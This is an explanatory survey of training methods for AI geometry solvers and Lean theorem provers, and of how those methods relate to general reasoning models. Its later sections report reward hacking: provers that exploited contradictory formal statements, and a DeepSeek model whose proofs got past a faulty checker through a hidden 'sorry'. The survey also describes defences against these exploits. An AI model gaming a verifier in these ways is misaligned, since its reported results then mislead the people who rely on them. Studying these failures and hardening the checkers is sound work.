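Throughout training, AlphaGeometry's model learned to predict the next token of a finished proof. It did not attempt problems or receive a reward. Solving a problem does not change its network, whereas AlphaProof learns from the proofs its search finds. The training was not expert iteration either, because the engine generated the training proofs from random diagrams, and none came from the model's own search.

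Trinh and colleagues use one term from reinforcement learning, calling the score that ranks sequences in the beam search a value function. But this score comes from the language model's text generation and is not trained to predict whether a proof will succeed.

Chervonyi and colleagues explicitly state that AlphaGeometry 2 "does not use any reinforcement learning techniques", and they suggest them as a way to solve the remaining problems. The deduction engine could have supplied the reward, since it checks whether each attempt succeeds. Supervised learning was a practical alternative because forward deduction produces theorems with their proofs, whereas AlphaProof's statements came without proofs.

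### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

Chervonyi and colleagues compare the systems on two sets of IMO problems. IMO-AG-30 contains 30 problems that the first system's language can express. IMO-AG-50 covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, with some split into parts.

| Solver | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, engine alone | 15 | 16 |
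| AlphaGeometry 2, one search tree | 28 | 38 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | 30 | 42 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |

The human figures are only a rough guide, because they convert partial marks into fractions of a problem.

Much of the improvement came from outside the language model. The formal language now handles moving points and linear equations between angles or distances, which raised coverage of IMO geometry problems from 66% to 88%. A rewritten engine cut the average running time on 25 hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. The engine also allows two names for the same point, so a proof can construct a point in a second way and then show that the two points are the same. The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary constructions. Several search trees now run in parallel and share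 the facts they prove.

AlphaGeometry 2 still depends on search. Its engine alone fails on 26 of the 42 problems that the full system solves. Without a search tree, the language models solved two of those 26 when they gave only their most likely answer, and nine when they gave 32 varied answers. At the 2024 Olympiad, the system needed only one added point, E, placed on line BI so that AEB is a right angle. This point created the similar triangles the engine needed, and the system finished within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

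DeepMind trained some of the new models from scratch on geometry, in sizes from 51 million to 3.3 billion parameters, using Gemini's architecture and training software. Others started from Gemini models that had already trained on mathematical text. At 3.3 billion parameters, the two kinds of model performed equally well on the 50 problems, so broader mathematical training gave no measurable advantage in geometry, at least after so much specialised training. But they suggested somewhat different points, so combining them improved the full system.

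In a separate experiment, a general Gemini model correctly translated 33 of 44 problems from English into the geometry language. People had done this translation for the 2024 competition.

The full system still solved only 20 of 30 formal problems from the hardest unused entries on IMO shortlists. It failed on eight IMO-AG-50 problems, six of which its language could not express. Chervonyi and colleagues attribute the other two failures to advanced techniques that the engine lacks.

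### How far can symbolic methods go without a language model?

The first AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems: its engine alone solved 14, and the learned model added 11. Later methods with no neural network matched that score and then beat it, so the 11 added problems are weaker evidence for the value of a learned model than they first seemed.

*Wu's method*, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, turns a problem's assumptions and claim into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points. It then checks whether the claim follows, without producing a proof that people can easily understand. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that it solved 15, or 21 when combined with AlphaGeometry's engine. Combined with the complete AlphaGeometry, it solved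 27, more than the average gold medallist.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) matched AlphaGeometry's reported score of 25 problems by adding points at random and rerunning a fast engine on ordinary processors. They solved 28 by preferring points with special properties, such as a midpoint that also lies on an existing circle. They report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, which would reduce its score to 24.

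This result shows that a score of 25 on this set is no evidence of learned mathematical insight. It does not cleanly compare random guessing with a language model, because Duan and colleagues' engine was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could also give the same point two names. The set is also fairly easy, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, according to user ratings on a Chinese Olympiad platform. AlphaGeometry 2 is stronger evidence that a learned model helps, since it solved 42 of the 50 problems and its engine alone solved 16, though nobody has yet reported a comparable score for Duan and colleagues' method on those problems.

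### Geometry systems that do use reinforcement learning

In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) took an approach that AlphaGeometry's developers had left for later. Their system, InternGeometry, starts from a 32-billion-parameter language model that reasons in ordinary language. The model can add points or propose intermediate claims, and it receives the engine's response before its next step. An attempt can take up to 200 steps.

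After supervised training on 7,000 examples, the model trained with a method based on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. A step receives a reward of 1 only if the attempt ends in a complete proof and the step was useful, meaning the engine proved a claim it proposed or the final proof used a point it added. All other steps receive 0.

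The training program generates new problems and adjusts their difficulty, measured by the number of deductions the engine needs, towards the level where rewards differ most from their average. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the average difference is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The model therefore trains mainly on problems it solves about half the time. AlphaProof's matchmaker similarly favours statements with mixed results.

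Reinforcement learning on problems of gradually increasing difficulty raised the system's score on IMO-AG-50 from 22 to 44. The score was 38 when the same problems were not ordered by difficulty, and 24 when the system trained only on hard ones.

The comparison with AlphaGeometry 2's score of 42 is weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. InternGeometry solved two more problems, the same two that Chervonyi and colleagues said AlphaGeometry 2 missed because of its engine. Zhao and colleagues had added theorems to InternGeometry's engine. They also stress that they used only 13,000 training examples, compared with 300 million for AlphaGeometry 2, but this count omits everything the general model had learned beforehand. InternGeometry also had up to 256 attempts at each problem.

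Some geometry systems still use supervised training. SeedGeometry, a specialised system trained on 230 million examples, solves 43 of the 50 problems. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) removes auxiliary constructions from synthetic problems and trains models to restore them, as Trinh and colleagues did.

### A system confined to geometry

The original AlphaGeometry is highly specialised. Its language model was trained only on synthetic geometry, and neither its vocabulary nor its engine can represent an ordinary algebra problem. Even in geometry, the models depend on the engine. When Chervonyi and colleagues had AlphaGeometry 2's models write whole proofs unaided, most of the individual steps were valid, but the models could not complete a proof. The full AlphaGeometry 2 is less specialised because some of its models were first trained on other mathematics, and InternGeometry began as a general reasoning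 model. Systems of very different breadth can therefore achieve similar scores in geometry.

The training method could transfer to other fields more easily than the trained model, but each field would need its own components. Trinh and colleagues list four: a formal representation of the field's objects, a way to sample random assumptions, an engine that derives their consequences, and a way to trace those consequences back through the deductions. They note that in combinatorics even the formal representations were still at an early stage.

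## How are the newer theorem provers trained?

Most of the strong Lean provers released since 2024 are language models that write a whole proof at once, often after long reasoning. Their developers reward proofs that Lean accepts, as AlphaProof's did. But they usually start from a model that can already read, program and do mathematics, and many use GRPO without a search tree.

### From single tactics to whole proofs

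AlphaProof's network receives the current proof state before it proposes each tactic. A whole-proof generator receives only the statement, so it has to predict what will remain to be proved after each tactic. Kripner and Straka (2026) point out in *NanoProof* that one model must then both choose tactics and simulate Lean. But whole-proof generation needs no special search software, because any language model can produce text, and the model can plan the proof in ordinary language first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Leanabell-Prover* that tree search has no such plan and requires a lot of computation as proofs get longer.

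*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of reasoning first by giving its largest model two prompts on the test half of miniF2F. When the model wrote the Lean code directly, it used about 760 tokens per attempt and solved 73.8% of the problems within 32 attempts. When it reasoned first, it used about 6,750 tokens per attempt and solved 82.4% within 32 attempts. The extra tokens alone don't explain the difference, because 8,192 direct attempts, which use about 29 times as many tokens as 32 reasoned ones, solved only 78.3%. Some of the gap may come from training, though, since the reinforcement-learning stage concentrated on the reasoning mode.

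### Learning from a group of attempts

GRPO, which DeepSeek first used for mathematics in ordinary language, has the model write a group of G attempts at the same theorem. Each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, which is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The *advantage* of an attempt is its distance from the group's average reward, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

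Suppose 4 of 32 attempts compile. The mean reward is 4/32 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65 for each success and (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38 for each failure. Training then makes the tokens of the successful proofs more likely and those of the failed proofs less likely.

| Successes out of 32 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
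|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 4 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

If none or all of the 32 attempts compile, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the theorem.

The algorithm also limits how far one update can go. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. For each token, GRPO maximizes

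min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. Zhang and colleagues set ε = 0.2. A token in a successful proof that had probability 0.10 therefore earns nothing extra for rising above 0.12, and one in a failed proof earns nothing extra for falling below 0.08. Many versions also subtract a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, but Zhang and colleagues left this out.

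Unlike expert iteration, GRPO learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones, provided at least one attempt in the group succeeds. It also needs no second network to estimate values, because it compares each attempt with the group's average. The drawback is that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A pointless tactic in a successful proof becomes more likely, and nineteen sound steps become less likely if a bad twentieth step makes the proof fail.

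### Why the choice of problems matters

If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, about 72% of groups of 32 attempts will contain no success. This wastes a lot of computation when each attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In each round, Ren and colleagues drew 256 problems and sampled 32 proofs for each, for a total of 8,192, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per proof. They used only problems that were hard for the model but that it could already solve sometimes. Zhang and colleagues also chose problems by how many of 32 attempts had passed.

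Early results with GRPO in Lean were modest. Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the miniF2F score of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, by only 1.8 percentage points. Search helped more. Kim and Yun (2026) report in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* that the trained model scored 48.0% with 32 attempts and 55.0% with RMaxTS, a tree search in which Lean checks steps while the proof is being written. The search had a budget of 3,200, so the comparison favours it.

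Zhang and colleagues suspected that the earlier models lacked habits that reinforcement learning could strengthen, such as noticing an error and going back. They gave Claude, Anthropic's general model, failed proofs with Lean's error messages and corrected versions, and had it write out the reasoning that leads from each failed proof to the corrected one. They trained their model on 19,000 examples with such reasoning and then applied GRPO, after which it reached 59.8% with 32 attempts. They had also added a lot of ordinary training data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from these habits.

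### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Another way to avoid groups without a success is to split the theorem into lemmas. Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, and the model proves each with probability 0.2. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so 32 attempts have a 23% chance of producing a complete proof. If the model works on each lemma separately, 32 attempts at a lemma have a 99.9% chance of proving it.

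DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, relies on this idea to produce its first training examples:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, thinks about the theorem in ordinary language and writes an outline in Lean. The outline is a series of intermediate claims, each with the placeholder `sorry` where its proof should be.
2. A 7-billion-parameter prover tries to prove each claim as a separate lemma. It may assume the claims that come before.
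3. If it proves them all, a program assembles the complete proof and attaches DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to it.

Ren and colleagues kept only theorems that the small prover had failed to prove as a whole. This gave them a few hundred examples in which informal reasoning leads to a formal proof. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, on these examples and a larger collection of proofs from expert iteration, then trained it further with GRPO. At first the model's proofs often didn't follow its own outline, so early in GRPO training they penalized proofs that left out the planned lemmas. They report that this made the proofs more accurate, especially for theorems that need many steps. They also used the lemmas as practice problems in expert iteration, much as AlphaProof trains on variants of a hard problem.

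The finished model solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems within 8,192 attempts. Before that, the small prover had solved 90.2% of the validation half using DeepSeek-V3's outlines, compared with 91.0% for the large model itself. Both systems had practised on the validation problems, so these two figures don't measure performance on new ones. Still, they suggest that a general model's ability to plan accounts for much of the system's strength.

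### Longer reasoning and self-correction

Kimina-Prover Preview appeared in the same month and also reasons at length without a search tree. Its developers created their first training examples in the opposite direction, starting with finished formal proofs paired with informal ones and using a general reasoning model to fill in the thinking that could have led from one to the other. Ren and colleagues report that the 72-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover solved 68.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem and 80.7% with 8,192. DeepSeek's model scored higher, but it is nine times as large, so the scores don't show that DeepSeek's method of creating examples is better.

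Goedel-Prover-V2, also from 2025, adds synthetic problems of graded difficulty and self-correction, in which the model revises a failed proof using the compiler's response. Kripner and Straka cite a miniF2F score of 88.1% with 32 attempts, close to what DeepSeek-Prover-V2 needed 8,192 attempts to reach. A newsletter article, *Goedel-Prover*, reports that even the 8-billion-parameter version outperforms DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. It also describes a step that restores some of the original model's generality to keep the trained prover from becoming too narrow. If so, the developers thought that losing breadth could make the model worse at proving theorems.

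ByteDance took the use of feedback further with Seed-Prover 1.5, which it trained to call tools. The model learns when to send a request to an outside program and how to use the reply. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that it solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. They also mention Leanstral, an open agent from the French company Mistral. It is meant for research-level formalization projects, which involve maintaining large files of definitions and lemmas as well as proving isolated statements.

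Decomposition remains common in the newest systems. As of August 2026, Logical Intelligence claims that its *Aleph prover* has solved all 672 PutnamBench problems, with an average of about 18 lemmas per proof and at about $74 per problem.

### Provers that kept the search

BFS-Prover still chooses one tactic at a time. It uses *best-first search*, which expands the most promising open state first, as GPT-f did in 2020, and it has no separately trained value function. The search also supplies training data in the form of pairs of tactics tried in the same state, from which the model learns to prefer the better one. Kripner and Straka give its miniF2F score as 72.95%. The second version reached 86.1% with 32 billion parameters, or 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, planned the proofs.

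Harmonic's Aristotle combines a fine-tuned proof-search model with Monte Carlo tree search and a separate process for informal reasoning. AlphaProof's search belongs to the same family of tree search methods. Ju and colleagues credit Aristotle with a gold-medal performance on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

NanoProof is a small, open reconstruction of AlphaProof. Kripner and Straka trained its 1-billion-parameter network from random weights, first on 10 billion tokens of text related to mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and finally by reinforcement learning on about 97,000 machine-translated statements. The last stage took 45 hours on four accelerators. NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems with 16 attempts at each. They estimate that it used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. It is not strong enough for Olympiad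 or Putnam problems.

NanoProof also shortens its proofs before training on them. A program deletes tactics one at a time and keeps each deletion if the proof still works. This shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. In one case, a proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) went from 30 tactics to three.

### Rewards for individual steps

GRPO treats every token in an attempt alike, which Kim and Yun tried to fix by rewarding each tactic separately. They based the rewards on Lean's report of where a failed proof first goes wrong. Every tactic in a successful proof scored 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it scored −0.1. They subtracted the group's average reward from each score and added the result to the ordinary advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which usually names the kind of step.

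In the earlier group, 4 of 32 attempts compile. In a successful proof, the advantage at these first tokens rises from 2.65 to 2.65 + (1 − 0.125) ≈ 3.52. In a failed proof, it falls from −0.38 to −0.38 + (−0.05 − 0.125) ≈ −0.55 for a sound tactic, and to about −0.60 for a faulty one. Training therefore still makes sound steps in failed proofs less likely, though it penalizes them slightly less than faulty ones. The formula matters more when no attempt compiles. The ordinary advantages are then all 0, but the step rewards of −0.05 and −0.1 remain, so the model can still learn something from the group.

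The measured gains are small. STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, scored 56.7% on miniF2F with 64 attempts before this training, about 57.9% with ordinary GRPO and 59.2% with step rewards. Its score on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, stayed at about 19%. With a model based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, step rewards beat ordinary GRPO on miniF2F by only 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between test runs. It is also unclear how much the distinction between sound and faulty steps contributes. When Kim and Yun penalized both equally, the STP-Lean model scored 0.6 points higher on miniF2F with 32 attempts and 0.5 points lower with 64.

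### What the provers start from

The table shows which provers begin as general language models. The scores are for the test half of miniF2F, with the number of attempts in brackets where attempts are counted similarly across systems. Versions of the benchmark differ slightly.

| Prover | Starting model | General pretrained model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (2024) | new network, pretrained on code and mathematics | no | 99.6% |
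| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024) | 7B base model specialised in formal mathematics | no, already specialised | 48–50% (32) |
| BFS-Prover (2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematical version of one | 73.0% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview (2025) | 72B language model | yes | 80.7% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671B | yes | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | large language model | yes | 88.1% (32) |
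| BFS-Prover-V2 (2025) | Qwen2.5, 32B version | yes | 86.1% |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | large language model | yes | 99.6% |
| NanoProof (2026) | random weights | no | 50.8% (16) |

For most of these systems, "trained on mathematics" describes only the last part of the training. The earlier part can also take far more computation. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model behind BFS-Prover took about 2,000 times as much computation as the whole of NanoProof, and BFS-Prover's reported budget doesn't include that pretraining. AlphaProof became very strong without starting from a general model, although Gemini translated its training problems.

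### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A reward from Lean is reliable only if the formal statement and the software that reports the result are correct, and the newer provers have exploited weaknesses in both. In Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Thomas Zhu describes a miniF2F test problem, `mathd_algebra_275`, with a faulty formal statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved it with `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with "false", so the proof only has to derive a contradiction from the assumptions.

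If a translator accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, such as x > 2 and x < 1, any conclusion follows, and Lean correctly accepts the proof. Trying to disprove statements, as AlphaProof does, would not catch this mistake, because such a statement is true and has no counterexample. A more direct check is to have the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone.

Zhu suggested that the model may have learned to recognize such errors during reinforcement learning. One example can't establish this, since looking for a contradiction is also a normal way to prove things. But any training set with contradictory statements creates an incentive to learn this, because exploiting the contradiction earns the same reward as a real proof.

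### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also produced invalid proofs. In a passage on skill discovery, Ren and colleagues had reported the "unexpected finding" that their 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had missed, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. The smaller model often used two unusual Mathlib facts about the sizes of sets, including `Cardinal.toNat`, and the paper printed two of its proofs.

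A day after the release, a Lean user named Wang Jingting noticed that both printed proofs used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing substantial. The discussion that followed is in Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025). The tactic searches Mathlib for a lemma that fits the goal. If it finds none that completes the proof, it lists partial suggestions and closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete, but DeepSeek's checking software evidently missed the problem.

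Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found them incomplete. Each also contained another error. Marco Dos Santos found that the Kimina team's checker flagged the first proof as relying on `sorry`. So in the paper's two printed examples, the discovered skill was a way to get an incomplete proof past the checker. InfoQ (2025) reported similar doubts from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI.

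The miniF2F results were barely affected. DeepSeek had released those proofs, and a text search found `apply?` in only one of them. In that proof, the model stated the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, from which the result follows, but put `apply?` where the inequality's proof should have been. The problem is in the validation half, so it doesn't affect the 88.9% on the test half. The PutnamBench proofs were not yet public, so the 13 extra problems remained in doubt. Later accounts credit the large model with 47 Putnam problems instead of 49.

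Participants disagreed about the cause. Jason Rute at first suspected that the model had found a subtle bug in Lean, because in a recent version even `#print axioms` failed to report the missing step in the miniF2F proof. Zhu replied that this was a separate fault and that DeepSeek had apparently never used the command. Another participant's tests supported Zhu, since the command failed in a preliminary release of Lean 4.19 but worked in 4.18. The mathematician Patrick Massot stressed that the kernel was sound and that the mistake was in a pipeline that didn't check whether the kernel had accepted the proof.

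Rute also wondered why a model with such a trick hadn't used it everywhere. A few days later, in Zulip Chat Archive (2025), he suggested that `Cardinal.toNat` changes the type level of a proof in a way that triggers the fault, so `apply?` alone would not always have worked. That would explain why the two appeared together so often in the small model's output. The model could have found a rewarded combination by chance and repeated it without understanding the checker.

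NanoProof had a similar problem. It found 12 false proofs in the validation half of miniF2F that were accepted by the Lean REPL, a program that lets other software send commands to Lean. When a proof was submitted one tactic at a time, the REPL did not have the kernel check what each tactic added. Lean rejected the listed example when Kripner and Straka submitted it as an ordinary file.

### How to make the check harder to fool

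The updated REPL checks the entire proof so far after every tactic. This catches the false proofs, but it also rejects some correct ones, because a proof with several branches looks incomplete when checked from any one branch. Kripner and Straka check only the newly added part, which saves time and avoids wrongly rejecting correct proofs. They then export every finished proof and verify it again in ordinary Lean, as Hubert and colleagues did for AlphaProof.

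The Lean users proposed several further safeguards:

- A checker should confirm that a proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, instead of searching the printed messages for a warning about `sorry`.
- A program outside the normal Lean session should re-examine the finished proof.
- The interface can reject any tactic that introduces a `sorry` as soon as the model tries it. Pantograph, another interface to Lean, already does this during proof search.
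- Lean's developers could make `apply?` fail when it finds nothing. Massot objected to making Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents, and suggested an optional setting.

The audit tool *ProofGate* checks a proof's axioms, looks for banned tactics, searches for counterexamples to the formal statement, and estimates how well that statement matches the original problem. Its developers applied it to the published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. Ju and colleagues checked their own proof of an open problem with Comparator, which checks a finished proof against a trusted copy of the statement.

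Even these defences have had gaps. A Lean release note describes a kernel bug, now fixed, that let a malicious program prove any statement, including false ones, even when Comparator was used. An independent checker called nanoda did not share this bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers therefore recommend the latest version of nanoda to anyone guarding against malicious proofs.

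The strict check has to run on every attempt before the model is rewarded. If developers recheck the proofs only after training, they can correct the published score, but the model has already learned from the false proofs. The check must therefore also be fast. Kim and Yun allowed Lean 15 seconds per proof. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results because it cut off too many valid proofs, while limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30, perhaps because they favoured shorter proofs.

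## Which methods have moved from theorem proving into general reasoning models?

Rewards computed by a program are now central to training general reasoning models, but in the best-documented case they were developed on math problems written in ordinary language, not in Lean. DeepSeek reported that it tried and failed to use tree search, the other half of AlphaProof's design, in training a general reasoning model. For most of the remaining methods, general models use something similar that did not come from theorem proving.

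Similar methods may appear in theorem proving and general reasoning models for different reasons. Developers of general models may have taken a method from theorem proving (direct descent), or both groups may have arrived at it separately, often from a common ancestor such as AlphaZero (parallel invention). Sometimes the methods share only a broad idea and work differently (resemblance).

### Rewards for answers instead of proofs

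GRPO, the algorithm that now trains many Lean provers, came from informal mathematics. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics problems in ordinary language. DeepSeek's researchers trained a programming model on another 500 billion tokens, including many mathematical web pages. After supervised training on worked solutions, they applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition questions. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question, and a second neural network, called a *reward model*, scored them. GRPO raised the model's score on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2% and on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

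Formal proof was a minor part of the work, and the reinforcement learning did not reward it. Before that training, the researchers gave the base model a few examples and asked it to outline proofs of miniF2F problems in Isabelle, another proof assistant. An existing automatic prover filled in the details, and the combination solved 24.6% of the test problems. The researchers also cite GPT-f among earlier systems that trained on scientific papers, but such papers didn't help their own models. Training on one large collection lowered the Isabelle score from 21.7% to 11.9%.

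DeepSeek's next step was to replace the reward model with rules. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers explain that models in large-scale training learn to exploit a neural reward model's mistakes, a problem known as *reward hacking*. They therefore used questions whose answers a program can check:

| Subject | Number of questions | How the model earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | its final answer matches the reference answer |
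| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | its code passes the tests |
| Science | 22,000 | it picks the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | its answer matches the reference answer |

A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. Lean removes that difficulty for formal proofs, and DeepSeek already had a Lean prover in 2024, so it knew about this option and chose not to use it.

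The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was later the starting point for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as well. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, also traces R1 back to GRPO.

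The published record therefore supports the view that theorem proving and general reasoning research developed this method in parallel. In 2022, Polu and colleagues were already training a Lean prover on proofs it had found and Lean had checked. STaR, published the same year, retrains a language model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer, and it is the precedent that *DeepSeek-R1* discusses. To train the finished R1 model, DeepSeek also sampled many solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, had another model tidy them up, and trained on the results. This is close to expert iteration, with an answer check where a prover would use Lean.

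Checking only a model's final answer is weaker than checking a proof, because a model can reach the right number through a faulty argument and still receive the full reward. Lean would reject that argument at its first invalid step. But developers can use answer checks on chemistry questions and logic puzzles that nobody has formalized.

GRPO may matter less than its popularity suggests. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after careful tuning. The starting model also mattered, since early attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME and the large gains came only with bigger models.

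*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's later popularity to its efficiency and R1's success. It uses a variant that keeps a group of answers only if the group contains both right and wrong ones. AlphaProof's matchmaker prioritizes problems in a similar way, but GRPO's own formula is enough to explain the rule without any influence from AlphaProof. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines GRPO as using right-or-wrong rewards from a verifier. That definition fits R1 and the Lean provers, but not the original 2024 version, which used a learned reward model.

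According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), SWE-RL applied GRPO to software repair and scored each proposed fix by comparing it with the one the programmers had made. It solved 41.0% of a human-verified set of software problems, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time. This scoring can undervalue a correct fix that looks different from the recorded one, whereas Lean accepts any valid proof.

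### What OpenAI has made public

OpenAI's path is harder to trace. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025), Hunter Lightman joined the company in 2022 and worked on a team, later known as MathGen, that taught models to solve high-school competition problems. In 2023 the company combined language models, reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering, in a project first called Q\* and then Strawberry. A new team under Daniel Selsam developed this further, and its work became part of o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024.

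Some of the 21 people OpenAI lists as foundational contributors to o1 had worked on formal proving, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-f paper, and Selsam, who had worked on Lean itself. The project has more ties to informal mathematics. Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, two of the 21, and project leaders Mark Chen, Lukasz Kaiser and Jerry Tworek all worked on OpenAI's 2021 paper about grade-school word problems. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that the system scored 55% on a test where children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

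Shared personnel show that OpenAI knew about formal methods, but not that it used them in o1. None of these accounts specifies o1's training problems or its reward. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1 as a merger of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. If so, o1 and AlphaProof both draw on that kind of reinforcement learning, and neither need have taken it from the other.

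OpenAI's researchers claim transfer more directly for later models, though from proofs written in ordinary language. Three of them led work on an experimental model that wrote gold-medal solutions to the 2025 Olympiad without Lean or any other tool. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alexander Wei said the team wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. His colleague Sheryl Hsu named two that OpenAI was already applying elsewhere: grading outputs that have no single right answer, and working on a hard problem for hours. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* gives a similar account. Sebastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, calls the company's training methods general in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. These are all the developers'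 own descriptions, and they include no experiments that an outsider could check.

### Google's theorem-proving data

Google DeepMind has come closer to confirming a direct link. When it announced AlphaProof in 2024, it also reported promising results from a separate system, built on Gemini, that reasoned in ordinary language, without needing problems translated into a formal one. In July 2025, it announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's general model with extended reasoning, had reached the gold-medal standard in ordinary language. The company said it had trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more theorem-proving data.

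The statement does not specify whether those proofs were in Lean or English, how many there were, or how much they helped. AlphaProof had by then produced a vast number of verified proofs, so reusing them would have been easy. But a model that has to write proofs for human judges could also learn from proofs in textbooks. Direct transfer from formal theorem proving is plausible here, but the only evidence for it is one sentence from the developer.

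The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a 2026 OpenAI statement about results from an internal version of Astra, the company's next general model. According to the statement, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Lean certified finished work here, whereas in AlphaProof it guides every step of the search. OpenAI doesn't say in the statement whether Lean also supplied rewards during Astra's training.

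### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's researchers tried to bring AlphaZero's method to a general model early in R1's development. They prompted the model to mark separate reasoning steps with tags, so that a Monte Carlo tree search could explore different continuations after each step. A value model, trained in advance, guided the search. The researchers then trained both the reasoning model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle. AlphaProof runs much the same cycle, with Lean checking the result.

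The first difficulty was the size of the search space. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 choices for each token, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible continuations of 20 tokens. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but the search then tended to get stuck on a path that looked better than its neighbours and was still not good enough.

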